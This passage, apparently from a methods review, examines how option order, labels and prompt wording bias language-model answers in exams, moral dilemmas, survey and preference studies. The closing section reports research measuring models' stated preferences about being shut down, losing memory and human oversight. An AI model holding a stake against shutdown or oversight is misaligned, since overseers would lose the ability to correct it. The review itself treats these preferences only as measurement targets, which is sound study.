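Even if position had the same effect on every question, swapping two options would change the model's answer only when its preference between them was weaker than that effect. Answer changes would therefore be concentrated in near-ties anyway, so the results can't show whether uncertainty strengthens the position effect or only makes an existing effect visible.

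### Does the bias come from the label or the position?

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023; published at ICLR 2024) and attributed the bias to the option labels. As Ovcharov describes their findings, the models put extra probability on the letter tokens themselves, whichever options those letters stood for. Ok and colleagues note that Zheng's team also found position effects, which varied with the model and the task.

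Some of Ok and colleagues' own results support this view. They estimated how strongly each model favoured each letter and found that its flipping answers mostly fell on the letters it favoured. Dividing the probabilities by these estimates spread the flipping answers more evenly across the letters, while dividing by the same estimates assigned to the wrong letters spread them less evenly. But each letter always appeared in the same position in these tests, so the estimates may include a preference for position. *GYROval* cites a preference for A in survey answers from 43 models, which may also include a preference for position if A was always listed first.

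Later studies that changed the labels often found that position mattered more than the label. When Seo replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order, Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first picture 51.8% of the time, slightly more often than before. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 candidates. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved toward the start, although the right answers were spread evenly. The models still favored early positions when the researchers reversed the numbering. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on Ovcharov's relabelled exam questions, described earlier, also suggest that position matters more.

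These findings don't refute Zheng's, because the models and tasks were different. The label effect may be strongest when the researcher reads the probability of a letter directly, and the position effect when the options are long or numerous, but no study cited here tests this. Only the crossed design described earlier can show which effect is biasing a new probe.

### What happens inside the model

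Research on the internal causes of position bias has mostly studied how much each piece of text influences the output, rather than how models choose between options. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, pass information between tokens through a process called attention. In models that generate text, a causal mask lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so the first tokens can influence everything that follows, both directly and through the tokens in between. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews mathematical proofs that this structure biases deeper layers toward early positions. It also describes attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first, that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their content.

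*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds two other features that compete with the mask. The residual connection carries each token's own information from layer to layer, and positional encoding gives the model information about each token's position. Together, the three often produce a U-shaped curve in which text near the beginning or end has the most influence. The theory's predictions closely matched measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset, with about 85% less error than two simpler versions.

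A U-shape fits how models use long documents better than it fits how they choose between options. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* also tested questions whose answer was in one of twenty documents, and most models did best when that document was near the beginning or end. In its multiple-choice tests, the first position was generally best. The structural theory also doesn't easily explain why models that share a causal mask can favor opposite positions, as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did when both answers were irrelevant. Training or the details of each model must account for some of the difference.

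More direct evidence comes from changing a model's internals and measuring the bias again. Ok and colleagues cite one method that removes the units contributing most to option bias, and another that alters attention heads and the vectors in the layers between them. The success of such methods suggests that identifiable parts of a network help produce the bias, but it doesn't explain why training biased those parts.

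### From exam questions to preference questions

A model can pass an order test on a benchmark and fail one on preference questions, even if its position effect is the same in both, because of the saturation described earlier. A position effect of 0.8 in log-odds barely changes the probability of an exam answer that the model favours by 4, but it is enough to reverse a preference of 0.3.

Labruna and colleagues found that moving the right answer changed Gemini 2's accuracy by 1.7 points when the passage was available, but the order effect on the Reddit arguments was 29.6 points. Huang's results on moral dilemmas, discussed earlier, suggest the same risk in frontier models.

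Order bias needs the closest checking in small models that answer without reasoning, particularly after worked examples, and in models of any size in a language the researcher hasn't tested. The tasks of most concern are forced choices between options the model finds hard to tell apart, which can include most questions about taste or values. Long lists of options also need extra care. Order bias is much less of a concern when a large model reasons through English exam questions, but a researcher who then asks that model about its preferences still needs to swap the options on the preference questions.

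## Does averaging over both orders correct the result?

Averaging over both orders corrects a position effect that is equally strong in each order, as long as the model's preference still affects its choices. In the earlier worked example, option X had a probability of 0.90 when it came first and 0.40 when it came second, and the mean of 0.65 showed a preference for X. A model that always takes the first option gives X a probability of 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The mean is then 0.5 for every pair of options, so the answers don't show which option the model would have chosen without the position effect.

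### When position outweighs content

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) explain this limit in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, which tested whether ten models could recognise their own writing. Each model saw a question with two, three or five answers by different models and had to pick its own. The researchers showed pairs of answers in both orders.

They assume that a model gives each option a score, made up of a fixed quality and some random noise, and picks the option with the higher score. The option in the favoured position gets a bonus, β. If option B is better than option A by δ, the model picks B with probability

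Φ((δ + β) / √2) when B is in the favoured position, and

Φ((δ − β) / √2) when it is in the other

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For δ = 1, the formulas give these values.

| Position bonus β | B in the favoured position | B in the other position | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
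| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.017 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 |

B is better by the same amount in every row, but the averaged preference for it shrinks to nothing.

Flipping also limits accuracy on questions with an answer key. By the earlier bound on flip rates, a model that flips on 40% of two-option questions can't average more than 80% over the two orders. Davidson and colleagues conclude that averaging over both orders once works only when the model is fairly certain of its choice. With a stronger position effect, averaging may take many samples in each order, which they expect to cost too much.

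Extra samples help because the model's rare choices of the unfavoured position still depend on content. In the row with β = 4, the model picks B 1.7% of the time when B is in the unfavoured position, but would pick A only 0.02% of the time if A were there. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Claude 3 Opus, which usually chose the last answer but was more often right when it chose the first.

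Reading exact probabilities also helps, because converting 0.9998 and 0.017 back to the score scale before averaging recovers the gap of 1. However, this assumes the position bonus is the same in both orders. When the bonus is this large, a small difference between orders can produce the whole measured preference. For example, if the bonus were 9 when B is in the favoured position and 7 when A is, a model with no preference would also appear to prefer B by 1.

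The position effect also varied between questions. It grew with the combined length of the answers, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no bias with two answers but a strong bias toward the last ones with three or five. Swapping the options within each item is therefore safer than subtracting one estimated position bonus from every item, because both prompts then have the same length and number of options.

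In this model, a position effect can't push the average past 50%. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. Position bias can't explain either figure, and the pattern supports the paper's conclusion that models tended to pick the answer they rated best, whoever wrote it. An average near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to recognise its own answers, or its position bias may hide that it can.

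### Indifference or a failed probe?

The same ambiguity led to a dispute over *Utility Engineering* (2025), which argues that language models have coherent value systems. The paper has models choose between pairs of outcomes, varies the order of the options, combines the results, and fits a utility to each outcome. The fitted model resembles the score model above, with an average utility and a variance for each outcome, so it treats two outcomes as equally valuable when the choices between them split evenly after averaging.

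Critics cited examples where the order of the options predicted the model's answer better than their content did. They argued that the preferences must be weak or masked by habits unrelated to values. *Utility Engineering* responds in an added appendix that order effects are how some models express indifference. A person forced to choose between two equally good options might always say "A", and economists who study forced choices would count that person as indifferent. A defender of the paper added that order is one of several sources of variance in the fitted utilities, and that this variance falls in larger models.

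The averaged choices can't settle the dispute, because an indifferent model that breaks ties by position gives the same answers as one whose preference the probe failed to detect. Indifference is plausible for many pairs, since order mostly changes answers when the model is close to undecided. The falling variance in larger models is weaker evidence, because these models may have firmer preferences or may just be better at answering forced-choice questions.

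Comparing each option with a third can help show whether a model is indifferent between the two. If a model is indifferent between Lisbon and Oslo, it should choose each over Rome about equally often. If it chooses Lisbon over Rome in both orders and Rome over Oslo in both orders, it ranks Lisbon above Oslo, even though the direct question didn't show this.

A researcher could also make one option slightly better, for example by adding a free museum ticket to the Oslo trip. A model that was indifferent between the trips and used order only to break the tie should now choose Oslo in both orders, provided it values the ticket. The clearest version of this test compares the Oslo trip with the same trip plus the ticket. One option is then plainly better, so a model that still picks whichever comes first isn't indifferent in any useful sense.

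### A case where order mattered little

Denney and DiGiuseppe's replication of a political science study shows that order can change individual choices while barely affecting the final scores. The original study ranked 1,402 survey answers by how much knowledge they showed of how interest rates are set. It paired each answer with twenty others, had language models judge which answer in each pair showed more knowledge, and converted the wins and losses into a score for each answer. When JEV judged the pairs in both orders, it picked a different answer in 8.8% of pairs, but the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

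The correlation is high partly because most of the changes were in close pairs, which have little effect on the overall ranking. Each score also combines about twenty comparisons, so a constant bias toward one position partly cancels if the answer appears in each position about equally often. The high correlation therefore supports the scale as a whole, but a researcher who needs the result for a particular pair still has to ask in both orders.

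Repeating the same prompt changed the winner in only 1.4% of 493 pairs, so chance variation can't explain most of the 8.8%. Averaging also helped GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When it saw each pair once, its stated probabilities were further from the human judges' verdicts than JEV's were (a calibration error of 0.145 against 0.071), but after averaging over both orders, the two models were about level.

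JEV's results also bear on the indifference dispute, because "equal or incomparable" was one of its answer options. It still chose a winner in both orders on 27,367 of the 28,040 pairs. Its winner changed with the order on 37% of the pairs where its choice had a probability below 0.50. JEV therefore often made order-driven choices when it could have chosen a tie, but this is only weak evidence against indifference, since it may have given "equal" a substantial probability that was not quite the highest. JEV is also not a chat model, and chat models may use a tie option differently.

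### Biases that remain after balancing the order

Balancing the order of the options removes only the biases that depend on their order. Huang's experiment with twenty moral dilemmas shows how large the remaining biases can be. In each dilemma, one course of action causes harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The questions come in matched pairs, twelve per dilemma. One question asks whether the model approves of a course, and the other replaces "approve" with "oppose", so a model with a settled view should say yes to one and no to the other. Huang printed "yes" first in half of the forms and "no" first in the rest. The experiment tested 23 configurations of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they requested. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other eighteen.

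Huang measures how much more often a model endorses the greater-good course when endorsing it takes a "yes" than when it takes a "no". This difference runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a consistent model. If d₁ is the difference with "yes" printed first and d₂ the difference with "no" printed first, then

position component = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

word component = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Averaging over the printed order removes the position component but leaves the word component. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, d₁ was −0.91, of which −0.21 came from position and −0.70 from a pull toward the word "no". Removing the word component also requires averaging over the "approve" and "oppose" wordings, so that "no" counts for each course of action equally often.

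In a yes/no question, "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang also had the models answer with neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no. Each question had eight versions that varied the verb, which label meant yes, and which label came first. Comparing the versions gave separate estimates of the model's stance, its preference for a label, its preference for a position, and its verdict attachment, a preference for affirming whatever the question proposes.

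| Model | Difference with "yes" first | Position | Word | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | about −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a check that balanced only the verb and the printed order, because its yes/no difference and its word component were both statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with neutral labels, it endorsed a course of action 42 percentage points more often when that meant giving the affirmative verdict (95% interval 27 to 58). Huang repeated the test with five sets of labels at three levels of reasoning, and this verdict attachment was positive in all fifteen cases, ranging from 16 to 42 percentage points.

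Surprisingly, the yes/no questions show almost none of this, even though "yes" is always the affirmative verdict. A pull toward the word "no" might cancel the pull toward affirming, or the neutral labels might bring out an attachment that ordinary questions don't. A follow-up test suggests that the wording matters a great deal. When Huang replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course, instead of changing only the verb, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero. The figure of 0.42 is therefore evidence about Luna's answers to one form of question and should not be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

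The Sonnet 4.5 figures are also somewhat uncertain. Only 43% of the model's planned sets of yes/no questions had a readable answer to every version, and its verdict attachment comes from eleven dilemmas. The word component is so large that missing answers seem unlikely to explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

Position effects also changed with the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured the first option in yes/no questions and the second when the labels were A and B. An order correction estimated in one format could therefore make the bias worse in another.

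### How a decisive answer hides susceptibility

Because of the saturation described earlier, a model can show a small bias even if it is easy to influence. To tell how easily each model was influenced, Huang needed a separate estimate of its stance on each dilemma. The models rated how acceptable each course of action was in 24 question forms, which varied the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". The stance θ is the rating of the greater-good course minus that of the rule-following course, and ranges from −1 to 1. Estimates of the same stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, so the ratings were much more consistent than the worst yes/no answers.

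Huang then fitted a curve with two parameters to each model's yes/no answers,

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where p is the probability of endorsing the greater-good course and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The parameter m is the model's susceptibility, or how far the form of the question shifts its answer along the stance scale. The sign is plus when the form favours the greater-good course and minus when it favours the rule. The parameter s shows how gradually the answers change from rejection to endorsement. A small s belongs to a decisive model, which switches almost at once. The table shows what the formula gives for a susceptibility of 0.3.

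| Stance θ | Decisiveness s | p with the form in favour | p with the form against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The form of the question almost completely determines the decisive model's answer on the close dilemma, but seems not to affect its answer on the dilemma where it has a clear stance. Averaging doesn't reveal the problem on the clear dilemma because the model gives the same answer in both orders.

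Among the models with small measured biases, the fit separates three cases. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had a susceptibility near zero, so it was robust to the form of the question. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fit suggests that it had hidden pulls toward both "no" and the first option. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that its answers revealed little about its susceptibility. The fit assumes that the form shifts the answer equally far in both directions, and the estimates depend heavily on the few dilemmas near the tipping point, so the Gemini result in particular is tentative.

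### Does reasoning remove the bias?

When models reasoned at length, the largest biases shrank. The yes/no difference moved toward zero by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position component from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the pull toward a word.

GPT-5.6-Luna's yes/no difference hardly changed as its reasoning setting went from none to low to high (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09). Its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22 over the same settings, an improvement that a researcher looking only at the yes/no difference would have missed. GPT-5.4-mini's yes/no difference rose from 0.01 with no reasoning to 0.19 at the low setting, then fell to 0.11 at the high setting.

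Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will do any. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls and Luna used none on 60.5%. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens and used a median of seven. A comparison between settings can test the effect of reasoning only if the researcher checks how much reasoning took place.

### Answers in the model's own words

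Huang also removed the labels by asking models to describe in their own words what they would do. A separate language model then read each reply and recorded the chosen course, if any. Judges from two model families both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Their 159 disagreements were all about whether a reply contained a choice, never about which course was chosen.

The stances from these replies agreed well with those from the ratings (median correlation 0.87), and equally well with those from the yes/no answers averaged over all the balanced forms. This is encouraging for averaging, because the balanced yes/no questions usually gave much the same stance as methods without a yes or no. It doesn't show that averaging over order alone would have been enough.

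Huang argues that the pull toward a word isn't just indifference, because the models usually committed to a course in free-text replies, where they didn't have to say yes or no. At least one of the twelve free-text prompts begins with "You must decide", which weakens this argument. Better evidence comes from comparing two models that were close to undecided on nearly every dilemma. Sonnet 4.5 had a word component of −0.70 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.03, so being undecided is not enough to produce the bias. The pull also largely disappeared when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels. These results concern words, so they don't directly settle the dispute about order in *Utility Engineering*, but the same comparisons would work for position effects.

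Using free text takes more work than reading probabilities, and the judge can make errors. In Huang's tests, changing the order or labels that the judge saw never reversed a recorded choice. But each dilemma offered two clearly different courses of action, and replies to vaguer questions could be harder to classify.

### Scoring each option separately

Another way to avoid order effects is to show the model one option at a time. Li (2025) proposes this in *Old Experience Helps*, which applies methods from survey research to text classification. Li had Llama 3.1 models sort 816 biomedical papers by whether their main contribution was an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Rearranging or reversing the question changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of the labels from the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

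Li's alternative is to ask a separate yes/no question for each category, read the probability of "yes", and renormalise these probabilities across the categories. Because each prompt contains only one category, the order of the categories can't affect the answer. With K categories, this takes K prompts, as many as the rotations described earlier.

Li doesn't test whether the resulting labels are more accurate or stable, and the method brings back the yes/no bias that Huang measured. Suppose a model's log-odds of "yes" are 1 for one option and −1 for another. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the first option gets 73% after renormalising. A bias toward "yes" that adds 2 to both log-odds lowers the first option's share to 57%, while an equal bias toward "no" raises it to 85%. The options' ranking and the gap of 2 between their log-odds are the same in all three cases. A researcher who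 uses this method should therefore compare the log-odds instead of the renormalised shares, and check the answer mass on "yes" and "no" for each prompt.

The same problem affects Li's reliability score, which measures how far the renormalised shares are from an even split. For a paper on health care priorities in Oregon, the smallest model's shares were 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337, and Li takes this to mean that the model was guessing. But a model that assigned a high probability to "yes" for all three categories would produce almost the same shares. Storing the original probabilities would make it possible to distinguish the two cases.

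Asking about each option separately may also measure something different from a choice. A model could say "yes" with near certainty to visiting Lisbon and to visiting Oslo, which would show that it likes both but not which it prefers. Huang's ratings were fairly stable across forms, so scoring options separately can work well. However, Denney and DiGiuseppe cite earlier research in which different models agreed more closely when they compared survey answers in pairs than when they rated each answer alone. The paired comparisons took about twenty times as many calls.

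## Which findings changed when the instrument was checked?

The P(True) confidence score looked no better than guessing until Guo and colleagues checked the instrument and renormalised the score. Other checks have instead undermined several findings about models' opinions and preferences.

### Whose opinions do survey answers resemble?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. They reported that base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, were closest to people who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Roman Catholic. Later researchers adopted their method of comparing renormalised label probabilities with the distribution of human answers.

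*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) applied this method to 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. People's answers split much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. Answers to the question about sex divide almost equally, while most people say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The 43 models, which had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, spread their probability about as evenly on one question as on another. How evenly a base model did so depended mostly on its size.

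To find out why, the researchers asked each question with its options in many orders, while keeping the letter labels in alphabetical order. They measured A-bias, the average probability of A over all the orders minus the 1/k expected for k options. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to answer A to every question.

Once the researchers averaged over the answer orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched the American population best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

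This suggests a much simpler explanation for the apparent opinions. A model that splits its answers evenly will most resemble the most evenly split group of people. In the polls Santurkar and colleagues used, the most evenly split groups by income, ideology and religion were lower-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent poorly, were the furthest from an even split in their categories.

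The even split is hard to interpret for the smallest models, because any model that always answers A will also show an even split after averaging over the orders. The result is more informative for the larger base models, because many of them were already close to an even split before averaging.

Answer mass was also a problem for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which needed an instruction to respond with a single letter. Without it, none of the five most probable tokens was an answer label on most questions, so the usual rule for filling in missing probabilities, described earlier, would have produced an even split.

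In a further test on some of the open models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters separately from the order. Label effects were more common than position effects. They suspected that the models gave A more probability because so many English sentences begin with it, so they replaced the letter B with I, which begins sentences even more often. The small models then favoured I. With letters such as R, S and N, label effects became somewhat less common, but position effects grew.

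These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the study's newest models are from the Llama 3 and GPT-4 generation. Newer models don't all lean toward A. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option on Ovcharov's exam questions, and the frontier models in Huang's crossed battery gave fairly stable ratings of moral dilemmas across many question forms. Neither study used census questions, so neither shows whether current models would still split their answers evenly on those.

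### An evaluator that had learned to pick the first reply

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects one of Kirin's earlier results. Kirin had trained a small network to read a language model's internal activations for two replies to the same request and pick the one a person had preferred. The network is a classifier, not a multiple-choice probe, but it makes the same kind of two-way choice and can have the same order bias. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy.

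The preferred reply came first or second at random during training but always came first in the test. When Kirin reran the test on 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. The evaluator picked the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of pairs. When its scores were averaged over the two orders, its accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 52.9% for always picking the longer reply. The activations therefore contain some information about what people prefer, but far less than the original figure implied.

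The first version included an order check, but it couldn't detect a constant preference for the first reply. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders. This showed that the evaluator responded to content, but a constant bonus for coming first doesn't change the correlation. Suppose a pair's score is b + c with the preferred reply first and b − c with it second, where c comes from the content and b is the bonus. The two scores then have a correlation of −1 across pairs, however large b is.

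The fixed order also produced a false account of the training. The table shows the evaluator after each pass through the training data.

| Pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy, averaged over orders | Mean bonus for coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

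In the first version, Kirin attributed the peak at the second pass to the learning-rate schedule. Only the order bias had risen and fallen, so there was no peak to explain. A researcher who used the second column to choose the best version of the evaluator would have picked the most biased one.

Excluding the pairs where the evaluator's choice depended on order would also have been misleading. Kirin's figures imply that the evaluator was right in both orders on about 19% of pairs and wrong in both on about 5%, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 79%. Those pairs are probably easier than the ones excluded.

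Not every error in the first version came from order. A simpler classifier had scored 84.5%, but the test set contained mirror images of its training examples, a problem that swapping the replies would not have exposed. Its accuracy fell to 61.5% after Kirin separated the two sets properly and stopped cutting off the ends of long conversations.

### Do models favour their own writing?

A large order bias doesn't always change the conclusion. Laurito and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Every model chose the model-written product description more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The same five models had written the descriptions, so the data could also show whether a model prefers its own writing to other models' writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared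 Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published counts to test for this preference.

Laurito's team showed every pair in both orders, and 27 of the runs recorded which position the model chose. In these runs, the rate at which the model chose the first option ranged from 0.109 to 0.923. Order determined the model's choice on between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%.

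An item decided by order counts once for the model-written text and once for the human-written text. If order decides a share q of the items, and the model-written text wins a share c of the rest, then the model-written text's overall share is

q/2 + (1 − q) × c

Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, compared with about 83% for descriptions by the other models, which looked like a bias against its own writing. But the order of the options decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions and 26% of the others. Solving the formula for c gives about 0.96 for its own descriptions and 0.95 for the others, so the apparent bias disappears. Mixtral 8x22B showed the opposite pattern on products, and its apparent preference for its own text fell from 12 percentage points to 0.2 when Żatuchin left out the items that order had decided.

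Order bias could create or hide a preference in a single comparison, but it barely changed the average. Across the four sets of comparisons with enough position data, the gap between a model's own text and other models' text averaged −2.6 points when items decided by answer order were included and −2.5 when they were excluded. Four sets are too few to show that this holds generally.

The full data also showed no clear sign that models favour their own writing. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as the writer's own model in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these assignments gave a preference at least as large. The test would have detected a preference of five points 97% of the time, but it could not reliably detect one of three points or less.

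The original finding that the models share a preference for model-written text did not change. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

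Invalid replies may also have affected one of the results. In three runs of the same comparison, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Those runs had 22, 94 and 142 invalid replies, out of 500.

### A pass mark that depended on option order

A small order effect can matter a lot when a researcher turns a score into a pass or a fail. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested a model on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social bias. Some KoBBQ questions ask which of two people did something when the text doesn't say. The right answer is the option meaning "unknown", but a biased model is likely to name the person who fits a stereotype. Han had decided in advance that, after safety training, the model should choose "unknown" on at least 93% of these questions.

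Han scored the model on the same 8,139 questions with ten different arrangements of the options. The model chose "unknown" between 92.60% and 93.16% of the time, failing under eight arrangements and passing under two. In a smaller test with every question in all three rotations, it chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first, 95.4% when it came second, and 95.2% when it came third. The model switched between "unknown" and naming a person on 7.8% of the questions, but most of these switches cancelled out in the total.

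The average score was also too close to the 93% pass mark for about 8,000 questions to show whether it was a pass. Even if the questions were all independent, the margin of error would be nearly 0.6 points, which is larger than the score's distance from the pass mark. Many of the questions share their wording, so the true margin is wider. The smaller test averages 94.4% over the three positions, which would pass, but it used a different mix of questions and dropped those without a readable answer in every position.

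The direction of the bias was much more stable. When the model named a person, between 93.7% and 95.8% of its answers fitted the stereotype across all ten arrangements. However, this percentage can't show whether the safety training made the model more biased. In Han's main test, it rose from 86.2% to 93.0% after the training, while the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535. The training had mostly taught the model to answer "unknown" more often. The model had already given stereotyped answers to 517 of those 535 questions before the training. As with Kirin's pairs, the remaining items are not a fair sample of the original ones.

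The comparison before and after training is better supported than the pass or fail verdict. The rate of "unknown" answers rose from 80.1% to 92.8%, an increase more than twenty times the range across the ten arrangements.

Han scored written replies rather than label probabilities. The scoring software excluded 416 replies as unreadable, but 146 of them named an option. The software missed the option's letter because Korean text followed it without a space.

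### Personality tests and the rest of the prompt

Researchers often give a language model a description of a person to play, called a persona, and then a personality questionnaire. They usually assume that the answers reflect the persona and the meaning of the questions. Schwager and colleagues tested this assumption on their 13 small open models, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five personas, five wordings of each persona, five task instructions, five wordings of each question and five sets of answer symbols. Each model answered every question in all 3,125 combinations. Only the choice of persona should have changed the answers, since the other changes were meant to keep the meaning the same.

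They measured the difference between two sets of answers by how far the probability would have to move along the five-point scale to turn one set into the other. Moving all of it from 3 to 4, for example, is a distance of 1. On a standard Big Five personality questionnaire, prompts with the same meaning gave answers that differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model.

They then estimated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained. If R² is the share of all variation that a part explains, then

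artifact share = (sum of R² for the four irrelevant parts) / (the same sum + R² for the persona)

For example, if the personas explain 20% of the variation and the four irrelevant parts together explain 30%, the artifact share is 60%. In the experiment, the artifact share was above 50% for a substantial fraction of the questions, including some put to the 14-billion-parameter models. The personas explained almost none of the variation in the smallest models and more in the larger ones. For most models, changing the task instruction or the answer symbols moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did.

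The 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 had high answer mass, with nearly all their probability on the answer labels, but changing the prompt without changing its meaning still moved their answers by about 0.6 points on average.

The study gives good evidence that these models' scores depend heavily on arbitrary choices in the prompt. Its percentages don't apply to other personality tests, though, because they depend on how much the five personas differ. Short descriptions of someone's hobbies and habits may contain little information about some traits, and more extreme personas would probably lower the artifact share. The researchers never reversed the order of the answer options, so the artifact share doesn't include order bias.

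### How much of a stated preference belongs to the model?

Studies of what models prefer use different questions, models and prompts, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the prompt format. The fifteen outcomes included being shut down, losing memory between conversations and having human oversight. The first format was a forced choice between two outcomes, using the prompt from *Utility Engineering*. The second and third measured how severe an outcome had to be before the model gave up the points offered with it. In the fourth, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes, and in the fifth, it predicted its own choice.

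Hung put all the scores on a common scale and divided their variance into parts.

| What the part measures | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes common to all models and formats | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Changes in that ranking between formats | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that hold in every format | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the format | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
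| Variation between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The headline figure, 87.6%, is the share of the model-specific preference signal that depends on the format. It uses only the two rows about differences between models: 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279). In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation averaged 27.8%, and 95% of the results were below 36.5%. Removing any one format, any one model, or a group of four outcomes that fitted one of the formats poorly left the estimate between 77.7% and 93.4%.

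The 87.6% figure leaves out the preferences that the models share, so it doesn't mean that 87.6% of every answer comes from the prompt. It also isn't direct evidence for or against a claim such as "most models would rather avoid being shut down". The same calculation on the first two rows suggests that about 62% of the variance in the shared ranking also depends on the format.

Agreement between two formats can be weak evidence when their questions are almost the same. Rankings from the forced choices and from the models' predictions of those choices correlated at 0.99, and rankings from the two formats with points correlated at 0.86. The correlations between the forced choices and the formats with points were only −0.29 and 0.01. This low agreement doesn't show that any format is faulty, because choosing between two outcomes and giving up points to avoid one may measure different things.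 Hung doesn't report how much of the format effect comes from order bias or low answer mass.

The 87.6% estimate covers only five of the eight models, because the analysis needed a score in every cell and the other three had gaps. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers to 63.3% of the prompts and refused 18.4%. Hermes, a model built on Llama 3.1, gave usable answers to only 37.1% and often hit the length limit. The estimate therefore describes models that readily answer such questions, and could differ for models that often refuse.

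Hung also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the differences between models would hold up with a new set of formats and repeats. For the full ranking of outcomes, reliability was 0.05 with one format asked once and 0.35 with the study's five formats and five repeats. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

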